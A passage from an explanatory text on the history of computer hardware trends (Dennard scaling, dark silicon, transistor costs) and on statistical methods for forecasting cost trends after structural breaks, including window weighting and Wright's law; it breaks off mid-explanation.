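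Dennard and colleagues reported in 1974 that leakage did not scale. It mattered little at first because threshold voltages were high. One of their designs had a threshold of 0.9 volts, and cutting that to 0.3 volts would have multiplied the leakage about a million times. The textbook chapter *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis, 2026) reports that by 2011 designers aimed to keep leakage to 25% of a chip's power, and that it reached 50% in some fast chips.

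Supply voltages fell much more slowly than Dennard's rules required. Hardavellas (2012) reports that transistor counts had grown tenfold in a decade while supply voltage fell only 30%. For chips of constant size, the rules would have required a 68% cut. Because energy depends on the square of the voltage, each switch used about five times as much energy as the rules allowed. Published dates for the end of Dennard scaling range from 2004 to about 2012, partly because voltages kept falling slowly for some years after clock speeds had stalled.

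### Which trends broke, and when

The first two rows below come from Hennessy and colleagues, and the third is calculated from chips they list. The energy row follows from Dennard's rules, with the voltage held constant in the right-hand column. The cost figures are from Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023), converted from base-10 logarithms to percentages.

| Yearly change, except where stated | Before | After |
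|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | +40% (1986–2003) | about 0% (2003–22) |
| Performance on standard programs | +52% (1986–2003) | +23% (2003–11), +12% (2011–15), +9% (since 2015) |
| Transistors per chip | +37% (1985–2001) | +45% (2001–10), +27% (2010–22) |
| Energy per switch, per generation | −66% | −30% |
| Cost of throughput (many tasks at once) | −44% (2000–05) | −22% (2005–15), −11% (2015–22) |
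| Cost of speed on a single task | −22% (2000–05) | −13% (2005–15), −5% (2015–22) |

Clock speed had the clearest break. The fastest processors ran at 3.2 gigahertz (billion cycles per second) in both 2003 and 2022, although the 2022 chip could reach 5.1 gigahertz in short bursts. At the old growth rate, it would have run at about 1,900 gigahertz.

Performance growth slowed in steps. Performance rose about 15-fold from 2003 to 2022, but at the old rate it would have risen 2,850-fold. The 15-fold figure overstates single-core progress, because since 2007 the software behind the best scores has automatically spread work over several cores. Hennessy and colleagues attribute the first slowdown to heat and to the difficulty of finding more instructions for one core to run at once. They attribute the second partly to the limits of using many cores, and the third to slower growth in transistor counts.

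Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb at Intel, explains the size of the first step. As Pillai (2013) describes it in *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, doubling the transistors in a processor makes it about 40% faster. A generation that also raised the clock speed by 40% therefore roughly doubled performance. Without the faster clock, only the 40% gain from extra transistors remains, which halves the growth rate on a log scale. The actual rate also halved, from 0.42 to 0.21 a year. Pillai likewise found that the slowdown came from chip design, not manufacturing equipment. Intel's earlier design approach had produced too much heat, and the multicore designs that replaced it made poorer use of extra transistors.

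Growth in transistor counts did not slow when Dennard scaling ended, and how much it slowed later depends on the chip. Hennessy and colleagues compare the 20 billion transistors in Apple's M2, released in 2022, with the 106 billion they expected from *Moore's law*, the doubling of transistors per chip every two years. Twelve years of doubling from their starting point of 1.17 billion gives 75 billion, not 106 billion. Nvidia's H100, also released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors, but it is a much larger and more expensive chip.

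The cost figures are the most relevant to a price-performance forecast, and they don't closely follow the physics. Coyle and Hampton matched SPEC benchmark scores to chip prices and allowed the trend to change in 2005 and 2015. They chose 2005 because Dennard scaling had ended around then, so the 2005 test is for a break at a known date.

The estimated slowdown in 2005 was 4.1 times its standard error for integer throughput, but only 1.3 times for single-task speed. If the end of Dennard scaling had been the direct cause, single-task speed should have shown the clearer break. Throughput kept improving at about the same rate until 2015. Its cost probably fell more slowly because chip prices changed, which fits the evidence from Intel's price lists. But the SPEC results come mostly from servers, so they may not describe what buyers of personal computers got.

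### Many cores and parallel chips

In 2004 Intel cancelled its projects for faster single-core processors and joined other makers in putting several cores on a chip. Slower cores are more efficient because they can run at a lower voltage. Cutting voltage and frequency by 15% each cuts power by 39%. Two cores at 79% of full speed use about as much power as one at full speed and can do up to 59% more work.

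That gain depends on being able to divide the work. *Amdahl's law* gives the speedup from n cores when a fraction s of the work has to run in sequence:

speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/n)

If s is 10%, eight cores give a speedup of 4.7, 64 cores give 8.8, and the speedup stays below 10 however many cores are added. If s is 0.1%, a thousand cores give a speedup of 500. Many office programs resemble the first case. Graphics and the training of AI models are closer to the second, because they apply the same arithmetic to large sets of numbers.

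GPUs suit such work because they have thousands of simple arithmetic units instead of a few complex cores. Google's AI chip, the TPU, is more specialised. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Patterson, 2023) describes why Google began designing it. In 2013 Google concluded that if 100 million people each spoke to their phones for three minutes a day, it would need an enormous expansion of its data centres to handle the load with ordinary processors. The first TPU left out circuits that general-purpose processors need and saved energy by using short number formats. Adding two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes about 50 times as much energy as adding two 8-bit integers. In 2016 Google reported that the TPU did about ten times as much AI work per watt as the alternatives.

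Costs kept falling faster for work that could move to these chips. Coyle and Hampton's figures imply that the cost of a GPU calculation fell 17% a year from 2015 to 2022, compared with 11% for throughput on ordinary processors.

### The "dark silicon" forecast of 2011

More cores did not solve the heat problem. In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling*, Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues (2011) predicted that chipmakers would soon have to leave much of each chip switched off, or "dark". They measured the trade-off between speed, power and area in existing processors, applied two forecasts of how transistors would improve, and searched for the best possible chip at each generation. They held the cores' area and power budgets at 111 square millimetres and 125 watts.

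Using the industry's official roadmap, the model projected an average speedup of 7.9-fold between 2008 and 2024 on 12 parallel programs. Doubling performance every generation would have given a 32-fold speedup. By 2024, more than half of the chip would be dark. With more cautious assumptions about transistors, the projected speedup by 2018 was only 3.5-fold.

The speed forecasts were good for general-purpose processors. The growth rates from Hennessy and colleagues imply a 3.8-fold gain from 2008 to 2018 and a 5.3-fold gain by 2022. Steady growth toward the forecast 7.9-fold gain by 2024 would have produced a 6.1-fold gain by 2022. The comparison is rough because the two sources use different test programs.

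Makers found ways to avoid the predicted outcome, in which half the chip would be dark. *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (Bin Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar, 2011), a reply published the same year as the prediction, argued that designers need not leave cores switched off. One alternative is to run all of them more slowly. For example, a 24-core Intel chip would use 255 watts with every core at full speed but has a limit of 165 (Hennessy, 2020). Phone makers combine fast cores with slower, more efficient ones. Makers also raised the power limit. One recent Intel server chip uses 270 watts, and the largest new chips use nearly 1,000 and need liquid cooling.

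A later version of the forecast, *Power challenges may end the multicore era*, warned that dark silicon might eventually make further shrinking uneconomic. More than a decade later, chipmakers are still paying for new generations, largely because of demand for AI chips. The 2011 study hints at why. Most of its 12 programs would not have run more than ten times faster even with 500 watts, because too little of their work could run in parallel. But when Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried a graphics program, the best design had 4,864 cores and only 8% of the chip was dark. Their average was a reasonable forecast for the programs they chose, but AI is much more like the graphics program.

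### Whether transistors still get cheaper

Before 2005, Intel's cost per transistor fell by about 35% a year. Whether costs still fall at all has been in dispute since the 28-nanometre generation of the early 2010s. (The names of generations once referred to the size of features on the chip, but are now mostly labels.) Makers print chips on discs of silicon called *wafers*, so

cost per transistor = cost of a wafer ÷ working transistors per wafer

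If a new generation doubles the number of transistors on a wafer, each transistor gets cheaper as long as the wafer costs less than twice as much. After 28 nanometres, wafers became much more expensive, partly because makers had to print the finest layers in several steps. The consultancy International Business Strategies argued in 2014 that the cost of a given amount of circuitry would stop falling. Intel replied that its cost per transistor was still falling because it was packing transistors more tightly. Both could have been right, since Intel and the contract manufacturers used different processes.

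Patterson takes the pessimistic side, arguing that wafer costs are rising faster than the performance gains from new processes. His evidence includes the shift to *chiplets*, small chips that makers join in one package. AMD, for example, has combined processor cores made on a 7-nanometre process with a connecting chip made on an older, cheaper one.

Chiplets also reduce waste. With the defect rate and yield formula that Hennessy and colleagues give for a 5-nanometre process, about 66% of 1-square-centimetre chips work, compared with 39% of 2.25-square-centimetre chips, so working silicon costs roughly 1.7 times as much per unit of area in the larger chip. Splitting a large chip into chiplets can therefore lower the cost per transistor without a new manufacturing process, although the packaging costs extra.

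It is still unclear whether the newest generation of chips made transistors cheaper. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, began volume production of 2-nanometre chips in late 2025 and says they hold about 15% more transistors per unit of area than the previous generation. At equal yields, transistors got cheaper only if the wafer price rose by less than 15%. TSMC doesn't publish that price, and press estimates of the increase in 2025 ranged from about 10% to more than 50%. At 10%, the cost per transistor would fall by 4%, and at 50% it would rise by 30%. Either result would be a sharp break from the 35% yearly fall before 2005. The performance per dollar of AI chips can't resolve the question, because it also depends on profit margins, chip design and number formats.

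### How much engineers could foresee

Engineers knew about the physical problem long before it affected clock speeds. Dennard and colleagues described it in the paper that introduced the scaling rules, and the Computer History Museum's *1974* lists a 1972 paper on the fundamental limits of this type of transistor. *Technical Perspective*, a 2013 commentary on the dark silicon forecast, notes that chip researchers had known about the "power wall" for more than a decade.

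Clock speeds had also been rising faster than smaller transistors alone could sustain. Between 1986 and 2003, Intel's transistors shrank about 12-fold, from 1.5 to 0.13 micrometres, which under Dennard's rules should have made them about 12 times as fast, but clock speeds rose about 190-fold. Much of the difference came from dividing each instruction into smaller steps, so that less happened in each clock cycle. An instruction took 5 cycles to pass through Intel's Pentium of 1993 and 22 in the Pentium 4 of 2001. Designers could not keep doing this, because each extra step needs more circuitry and power, and by 2010 Intel had gone back to 14 cycles.

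The industry was still slow to change its targets. According to a New York Times article that Pillai quotes, people widely assumed around 2001 that clock speeds would be easy to keep raising. Even the official roadmap of 2010, seven years after the stall, implied that a 3-gigahertz processor would reach nearly 12 gigahertz by 2024. The more cautious forecast that Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested implied about 4 gigahertz, which was much closer to what happened. An official target that assumes someone will solve a known physical problem is therefore not much safer than an extrapolation.

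A forecaster in 2003 who took the heat problem seriously could have predicted that clock speeds would stall within a few years, and could have used Pollack's rule to estimate the first slowdown in performance quite accurately. Neither prediction would have been enough to forecast the cost of computing, which also depended on Intel's pricing, how much power buyers would accept and which programs they wanted to run. Someone who applied the clock-speed slowdown to all computing would have badly underestimated how cheap the calculations behind AI would become.

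## How to forecast after a suspected break

A forecaster who suspects that a trend has changed has to decide how much to rely on the older data. The years since the break describe the current trend, but there are usually only a few of them. An average over three noisy years can be further from the current trend than an average over twenty, even if most of the twenty came before the break.

### When old data still help

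Suppose a record has m yearly changes before the break and n after it, all with volatility K, and the trend rate changed by δ at a known date. The average of the post-break changes is unbiased, so its mean squared error is simply its variance, K²/n. The average of all the changes has a smaller variance, K²/(m + n). But a share m/(m + n) of its data comes from the old trend, which biases it by that share of δ. Its mean squared error is

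(mδ ÷ (m + n))² + K² ÷ (m + n)

This is smaller than K²/n when

|δ| < K√(1/n + 1/m)

The right-hand side is the standard error of the difference between the two averages. If the true change is smaller than one standard error, ignoring the break and using all the data gives a better forecast. The horizon doesn't affect this choice, because a forecast that starts from the latest price multiplies any error in the trend rate by the same number of years whichever data are used.

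For hard drives, with a K of 0.32, 19 yearly changes before the break and three after it, the threshold is about 0.20 a year, half the change a two-standard-error test requires. If the trend rate halved, a change of 0.29, post-break data alone would give the better forecast after two years, but the change would take seven years to reach two standard errors. The corresponding times are one and five years for transistors, and four and 17 years for DRAM.

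These thresholds apply to the true change, which nobody knows. An observed difference of one standard error is weak evidence of a break, since chance produces a difference at least that large in about a third of unbroken series.

### The best weight on the new data

A forecaster can also mix the two averages. If w is the weight on the post-break average and 1 − w the weight on the pre-break average, the mean squared error is

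w²K²/n + (1 − w)²(δ² + K²/m)

and the weight that minimises it is

w = (δ² + K²/m) ÷ (δ² + K²/m + K²/n)

The table applies this to the hard drive example. The errors are root-mean-square errors in the estimated trend rate.

| True change in trend rate | Best weight on the three new years | Error, all data | Error, new years only | Error, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
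| 0.10 | 31% | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 57% | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 0.29 (rate halves) | 72% | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 0.40 | 83% | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

An error of 0.26 a year makes a five-year forecast wrong by a factor of 3.7, while an error of 0.16 makes it wrong by a factor of 2.2.

*Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, 2013) derives an equivalent formula for the weight on each observation. Each post-break year should count 1 + mδ²/K² times as much as a pre-break year. If the hard drive trend rate halves, each post-break year counts about 17 times as much, but 19 pre-break years together still carry more than a quarter of the total weight.

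The forecaster has to estimate δ, and using the difference between the two averages tends to overstate the break. Noise pushes the averages apart even when the trend has not changed, so their squared difference exceeds δ² by K²(1/n + 1/m) on average. In an unbroken hard drive series, using this average value for δ² in the formula gives the last three years a weight of 57% instead of the correct 14%.

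If the break date has to be estimated by a search, the break must be larger before post-break data alone forecast better than the full record. The threshold is one standard error when the date is known. In *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, Boot and Pick (2019) calculated that a search raises it to about 1.2 for a break 85% of the way through the record, and to 3.0 for one 15% of the way through. These figures assume a long series, so they are probably too low for hardware. A confidence interval may not narrow down the date either. Casini and Perron report that the method with the most reliable coverage sometimes gives an interval that covers the entire record, even when the break is very large.

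Boot and Pick also turned the threshold into a test. An analyst who knows the break date needs an observed difference of 2.65 standard errors to conclude at the 5% level that discarding the old data will improve the forecast, compared with 1.96 in the ordinary test. In a large database of US economic series, breaks that mattered for forecasting were a third to a half as common as Andrews's test suggested. Forecasts adjusted only for those breaks had smaller errors on average than forecasts adjusted for every break his test found.

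A true change of one standard error is worth acting on, but an observed change of two may not justify discarding the old data. Averaging a forecast from all the data with one from only the post-break data handles this better than choosing between them. If z is the observed difference in standard errors, Boot and Pick's version of the best weights gives the all-data forecast a weight of 1/(1 + z²) and the post-break forecast the rest. A difference of one standard error splits the weight evenly, and a difference of two leaves 20% on the all-data forecast. If the break is small and its date is estimated, even this average is less accurate than the all-data forecast.

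### Methods that do not need a break date

The simplest alternative is a *rolling window*. The forecaster averages the last five yearly changes, say, and moves the window forward each year. Five years of transistor data give a standard error of 0.11, and the forecaster bears that cost permanently, whether or not the trend ever breaks. The best single window usually reaches back a little before the break. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann, the economists who worked this out in 2007, give its length as

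n ÷ (1 − K²/(2nδ²))

unless the break is so small that all the data should be used. Three years after a halving of the trend rate, the best window is about four years for hard drives and six for DRAM.

*Exponentially declining weights* avoid a sharp cut-off. Each year's weight is a fixed fraction γ of the next year's, and the forecaster scales the weights to add up to one. At γ = 0.9, an observation's weight halves in under seven years. This method suits a trend rate that drifts a little every year, like the gradual slowdown that Rosenthal expected for hard drives. Pesaran and colleagues' formula gives 0.9 as the best value when the typical yearly drift is about a tenth of K. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) suggests averaging forecasts with several values of γ, for example between 0.96 and 0.99. Those values suit long records, but in a yearly hardware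 series they give nearly equal weights, since at 0.96 a ten-year-old observation still counts two-thirds as much as the newest.

Pesaran and Timmermann also proposed averaging over windows:

1. Choose a shortest window, such as three years.
2. Estimate the trend rate from the last three years, the last four, the last five and so on, up to the whole record.
3. Take the plain average of all these estimates.

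Recent years appear in every window and old years in only a few, so the weights decline with age without anyone choosing a rate. Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, calculated the exact errors for a random walk whose trend rate breaks. With 100 observations and no break, averaging raised the mean squared error by only about 1% of the variance of a single shock. With a recent break as large as K, it lowered the error by 19% to 40% of that variance, depending on the date of the break and the choice of windows. When there is no break, averaging adds more error in a short record, but the increase is still small. In the hard drive example, averaging windows of three to 22 years gives a typical error of 0.09 if the trend never broke and 0.21 if it halved, compared with 0.07 and 0.26 when using all the data.

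Pesaran and colleagues developed *robust weights*, which average the weights that would be best for each possible break date, treating all dates as equally likely. In long records the size of the break hardly affects these weights, so the forecaster does not have to estimate it. If the yearly changes are numbered from 1 (the oldest) to T (the latest), change t gets a weight of ln(T/(T − t)) and the latest change gets ln T. Each weight is then divided by the total. With 18 yearly changes, the latest gets 16% of the weight and the oldest 0.3%.

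### Choosing a window by rule

Work from 2026 tries to let the data choose the window. Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, keep the longest window that fits recent data about as well as shorter windows do. Applied to a trend rate, with errors measured by their squares, the rule works like this:

1. Calculate the average change over each shorter window.
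2. Resample the years in that window many times, with replacement, and record how far the resampled averages fall from the actual one.
3. Take the distance that 90% of the resampled averages stay within. This is the tolerance for that window.
4. Reject a long window if its average differs from that of any shorter window by more than the shorter window's tolerance.
5. Use the longest window that survives.

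In simulations and on financial data, this rule usually gave smaller losses than fixed windows, and it reacted faster to the 2008 crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. But Li and colleagues designed it for records with hundreds or thousands of observations. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (Djogbenou, 2026) estimates the current state of the trend from a long pilot window, then picks the shorter window whose forecast comes closest to that estimate. This method uses a large set of related variables and assumes the trend changes smoothly, so it is even less suited to 20 yearly prices.

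The next table applies the methods to the invented series used earlier to illustrate break tests. The series changes by an average of −0.50 a year for the first ten years and −0.25 a year for the next eight.

| Method | Estimated trend rate | Cost in five years, % of today's |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 years | −0.39 | 14 |
| Rule of Li and colleagues | −0.35 | 17 |
| Declining weights, γ = 0.9 | −0.34 | 18 |
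| Average over windows of 3 to 18 years | −0.32 | 21 |
| Robust weights | −0.31 | 21 |
| Boot and Pick's mixture, date known | −0.27 | 26 |
| Last eight years, date known | −0.25 | 29 |
| Rolling window of five years | −0.25 | 29 |

Li and colleagues' rule, with a normal approximation in place of resampling, selects a 15-year window that includes seven years from before the break. With so few data, the rule's tolerances are too wide to detect the break.

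### How the methods compare

We can rank the methods using simulations, but not from one invented series. Pesaran and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each of several settings. The table shows their results for series of 50 observations with a break five observations before the end. Each figure is the mean squared error of a forecast one period ahead, divided by the error from weighting all the data equally, so a figure above 1 means the method did worse than ignoring the break.

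| Method | Break of 0.5K | Break of K | Break of 2K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best weights, size and date known | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Robust weights, break somewhere in the last quarter | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Robust weights, date unknown | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Average over windows | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Declining weights, γ estimated | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Best weights, size and date estimated | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
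| Post-break data only, date estimated | 1.06 | 0.86 | 0.34 |

A halved trend rate is a change of about 1.0K for transistors, 0.9K for hard drives and 0.6K for DRAM, so the first two columns matter most for hardware. For changes of this size, estimating the break date and discarding all earlier data is a poor strategy, and it is worth doing only when the break is so large that its date is obvious.

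Knowing roughly when the break happened makes forecasts much more accurate. For a break of size K, telling the forecaster that it lay in the last quarter of the record reduced the relative error from 0.81 to 0.66, close to the 0.63 possible with perfect knowledge. Engineering evidence can supply a rough date. For example, HAMR's failure to arrive by 2010 and the stall in clock speeds around 2004 each pointed to a break within a period of a few years, independently of prices.

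The comparison understates the differences for long-range forecasts, because errors in the trend rate matter much less one period ahead than over several years.

Tests on real data give similar but less decisive results. When Pesaran and colleagues forecast economic growth in nine industrial countries from 1994 to 2009, methods that relied on estimated break dates did poorly, and robust weights gave the largest improvement over equal weights. Pesaran and Pick forecast weekly returns on 20 stock index futures and found that averaging over windows had the lowest average error, though many of the differences were not statistically significant. Neither test involved hardware or any other technology.

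A forecaster who can't choose between methods can average their forecasts. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) reviews many studies in which a plain average beat weights fitted to past performance, and its own simulations show that this can happen after breaks. One reason is that errors from before a break are a poor guide to which method will do best afterwards. But the paper also finds that one poor forecast can spoil a plain average, so a forecaster should first drop any method that clearly doesn't suit the case.

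### Matching the response to the pattern

All these methods change the estimated trend rate, which is the right response to a slope change but not to every surprise. A forecast also needs a starting point, and choosing it is a separate decision from choosing the rate.

| Pattern | Starting point | Trend rate |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | Old trend line | Old rate, leaving out the odd price |
| Level shift | Latest price | Old rate, leaving out the year of the jump |
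| Slope change | Latest price | Weighted towards recent years |
| Cycle | Trend line through complete cycles | Average over complete cycles |
| Gradual slowdown | Latest price | Declining weights |

Forecasters who use a fixed trend line can move its starting point with *intercept correction*, which the economists Michael Clements and David Hendry studied at length. The forecaster adds the latest forecast error, or an average of the last few, to every future forecast. If a price is 30% above the line today, the corrected forecast stays 30% above the line in every later year. For a trend line in log cost, a full correction starts the forecast at the same point as a random walk. Intercept correction works well after a level shift. After a slope change, it removes the accumulated error, but the forecast keeps falling at the old rate, so a new error grows.

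Applying the same correction to yearly changes is riskier. If costs fell 10% last year instead of the expected 30%, adding that whole error to each future change amounts to estimating the trend rate from a single year.

Whether a correction helps depends on how long disturbances last. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) simulated two ways of correcting a combined forecast when the persistence of the underlying processes changes partway through. When persistence rose, the corrections cut the mean squared error after the break by 38% to 45%. When it fell, they raised the error by 11% to 21%. In every case the corrections did worse in the first 12 periods after the break than later. A forecaster who corrects for a price spike similarly assumes that the spike will last, and has the least evidence for that when the spike has just begun.

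### A shortage forecast two ways

Suppose the cost of a product halves every two years, and on that trend a unit should cost $100 today. A shortage has pushed the price to $300. The forecast for τ years ahead is

trend cost × 3^(ρ^τ)

where ρ is the fraction of the premium, measured in logs, that survives each year. If ρ is 1, the premium is permanent and the forecast simply starts from today's price. If ρ is 0.5, half the premium disappears each year. Baumgärtner and Farmer use this kind of fading deviation to forecast the non-turbine costs of wind farms, with a ρ of about 0.5 for the global average and 0.7 for the gap between one country and the average.

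| Price per unit | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium lasts (ρ = 1) | $212 | $150 | $106 | $75 | $53 |
| Premium fades (ρ = 0.5) | $122 | $66 | $41 | $27 | $18 |
| Average, with a 30% chance that it lasts | $149 | $91 | $60 | $41 | $29 |

Starting from the latest price carries the shortage's effect into every later year, so the two forecasts for year 5 differ by almost a factor of three. A buyer who needs a fixed number of units can use the weighted average to calculate the expected bill. The average is less useful for predicting the actual price, which in year 3 is likely to be nearer $41 or $106 than $60.

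A buyer with a fixed budget should average the number of units instead. In year 3, the expected number is the number the budget would buy at about $50 each, because it buys many more units if the low price occurs. To get a prediction interval, the forecaster can simulate future prices, drawing 30% of the paths from the first case and 70% from the second, and adding ordinary yearly shocks to both.

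The 30% depends on the forecaster's judgement about what caused the rise. If margins explain most of it, as in the memory shortage of 2025–26, the forecaster should ask how soon competitors can add capacity. A forecaster who also suspects that technical progress has slowed should add a third case, in which the premium fades but the trend rate has changed, as happened after the Thai floods.

The worst mistake is to let the shortage distort the trend rate as well as the starting price. A five-year window that ends at $300 gives an estimated trend rate of −0.13 instead of −0.35. Starting from $300 at that rate, the forecast for year 5 is $159, three times the forecast with a permanent premium and nearly nine times the forecast with a fading one. Methods that favour recent years are the most prone to this error. During a shortage, it is safer to estimate the trend rate from data that end before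 the shortage began, or from production costs if the makers' accounts allow it.

### Replacing time with cumulative production

A different response is to stop measuring progress by the calendar. *Wright's law*, named after an engineer who studied aircraft costs in 1936, is the observation that the cost of a product falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In logs,

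change in log cost = ω × change in log cumulative production

where ω is negative. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r, the trend rate is ωr and Wright's law gives the same forecast as a fixed trend in time. If production growth slows, the trend in time breaks but ω does not.

Suppose transistor output grows 80% a year and then stops growing. While output was growing, each year added 80% to the cumulative total. With flat output, the total grows 44% in the first year, then 31%, 24% and 19% in the next three. At the ω that Lafond and colleagues estimate for transistors, the yearly fall in cost shrinks from 39% to 27%, 20%, 16% and 14%. This is a severe slowdown over time, but the points stay on a straight line when log cost is plotted against log cumulative production.

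To check whether slower production growth could explain a slowdown in cost declines, an analyst can divide the average change in log cost by the average change in log cumulative production, separately for the periods before and after the suspected break. If the two ratios are similar, slower production growth is enough to account for the slowdown. If the later ratio is much closer to zero, each doubling of cumulative production now brings a smaller saving, and the break remains when cost is plotted against cumulative production instead of time.

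Lafond and colleagues compared the two approaches on 51 technologies, making each hindcast from five yearly changes. The errors were nearly the same, even though the Wright's law forecasts had the large advantage of using actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would not have had. Wright's law did slightly better, mainly at the longest horizons, for which there were few forecasts.

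| | Fall in cost per doubling | Yearly growth of cumulative production (log) | Trend rate implied by Wright's law | Measured trend rate | Volatility around time trend | Volatility around Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 44% | 0.58 | −0.49 | −0.50 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| DRAM | 38% | 0.63 | −0.43 | −0.45 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Hard drives | 47% | 0.61 | −0.55 | −0.59 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

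Knowing production barely reduces the unexplained variation for transistors and DRAM, and for hard drives Wright's law fits worse than a plain time trend.

The two methods perform alike because production usually grows exponentially, and adding up all past output smooths the growth further. Yearly growth in hard drive output had a standard deviation of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for cumulative output. In these data, cumulative production was little more than a proxy for time. The comparison can't show which method copes better with a break, because production rarely departed from its trend.

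Solar power may eventually be a case where extending a trend in time and applying Wright's law give different forecasts. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast a median cost of about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 by extending the trend in time. But at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so deployment has to slow before then. With plausible slower deployment, Wright's law gives $12 to $15 instead. Hardware forecasters face the same choice of method whenever a market nears saturation.

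### Whether production lowers cost

Wright's law justifies this switch only if making more of something makes it cheaper. The main objection is that the causation also runs the other way, because people buy more when prices fall. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge this but leave it out of their model.

An analyst can find that production greatly reduces costs even when it has no effect on them. Suppose better technology lowers log cost by 0.30 a year, regardless of production. Each 1% fall in price raises sales by 1.5%, and log sales would grow by 0.05 a year even at constant prices. Log output then grows by 0.50 a year, and log cumulative output eventually grows at the same rate. The analyst will estimate ω at −0.60 and conclude that every doubling of production cuts costs by 34%.

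If technology then slows so that log cost falls by only 0.15 a year, output growth eventually drops to 0.275 and the estimated ω becomes −0.55, or a 31% saving per doubling. The break almost disappears when cost is plotted against production, even though its cause was entirely technological. Someone who blamed slow sales and subsidised production would not restore the old trend.

For memory and storage, the choice of unit adds to the problem. If an analyst measures production in gigabytes shipped, a denser drive both lowers the cost per gigabyte and raises production, even if the factory makes no more drives than before.

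Evidence from outside computing is mixed on whether growing experience lowers costs. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of American production in the Second World War, when military demand raised output for reasons that had little to do with price. Higher demand appeared to lower costs, but Wright's law and a simple time trend predicted costs about equally well. Lafond and colleagues cite contrary evidence from technologies whose costs kept falling exponentially although experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

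For hardware, Wright's law is most useful for building scenarios. If a forecaster has independent reasons to expect production growth to slow, such as a shrinking market for personal computers, the law gives a rough estimate of how much the decline in costs would slow. The forecaster still has to predict breaks, because production growth can break too. Errors in the production forecast then carry over into the cost forecast.

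## How to allow for breaks that have not happened yet

The methods described so far estimate the current trend rate and assume it will last. That assumption is usually safe over two or three years, but the rate may well change again over ten or twenty, so a long-range forecast has to allow for breaks at unknown dates.

### A simple model of future breaks

Suppose slope changes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and each one changes the trend rate by an amount with mean zero and standard deviation s. A change of δ that happens u years from now has τ − u years to act before the forecast date, so it moves the log cost by δ(τ − u). Early breaks therefore do far more damage than late ones. Adding up the variance over all possible dates gives

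added variance = λs² × ∫(τ − u)² du = λs²τ³/3

where u runs from 0 to τ. Ordinary forecast error has a variance of K²(τ + τ²/m), which grows more slowly.

The table uses the volatility of transistors (K = 0.24, with 37 past changes), λ = 0.05 and s = 0.25. These values of λ and s mean that a break happens every 20 years on average and is typically as large as a halving of the transistor trend rate. Both values are illustrations, not estimates.

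| Variance of error in log cost | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 1.77 |
| Added by future breaks | 0.001 | 0.13 | 1.04 | 8.33 |
| Total | 0.06 | 0.46 | 1.77 | 10.11 |

Future breaks matter little for a five-year forecast here, but after about eight years they become the largest source of error. The median ten-year forecast is 0.7% of today's cost. Its 95% interval runs from 0.12% to 3.8% if the forecast ignores future breaks, and from about 0.05% to 10% if it allows for them.

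Doubling λ doubles the added variance, and doubling s quadruples it. For transistors, the next table shows how many years pass before future breaks outweigh ordinary error.

| Average frequency of breaks | s = 0.10 | s = 0.25 | s = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 50 years (λ = 0.02) | 43 | 14 | 8 |
| One in 20 years (λ = 0.05) | 24 | 8 | 5 |
| One in 10 years (λ = 0.10) | 16 | 6 | 3 |

With a λ of 0.05, the chance of no break in ten years is e^(−0.5), or 61%, so all the added variance comes from the other 39% of possible futures. A 95% interval based on the total variance is about right in this example, but a 50% interval would be too wide. Simulating several thousand paths, some with breaks and most without, avoids this problem.

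The assumption that breaks average zero may be too optimistic. Improvement slowed in clock speeds, hard drives and DRAM, and the main example in the other direction is the mid-1990s acceleration. If the average break raises the trend rate by d, the expected log cost rises by λdτ²/2. With d = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, the cost in ten years is 28% higher.

### Estimating λ and s from a handful of breaks

The obvious estimate of λ is the number of past breaks divided by the number of years observed. Three breaks in 60 years give 0.05, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.15. The estimate of s from the sizes of three breaks is even less precise. If it is 0.25, the interval is 0.14 to 0.93. The formula uses s², so the added variance is uncertain by a factor of more than 40.

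Both estimates are also biased. Tests miss small breaks, which makes λ too low and s too high, and noise exaggerates the measured size of the breaks they find. The choice of series can distort the estimates more than either of these biases. In the Federal Reserve study of chip prices from 1975 to 2004, the index for processors had two breaks in about 16 years, with a typical size of 0.56. Those figures make λs² about 13 times as large as in the example above, but much of that movement did not come from manufacturing. An analyst who wants λ and s for the technology should estimate them from costs wherever possible, and should include series that never broke.

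Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, offer a way to learn from a few breaks without treating the estimates as exact. Their method is *hierarchical*, meaning that it estimates the behaviour of each period between breaks and, one level up, how much those periods differ from each other. Applied to a trend rate, it works like this:

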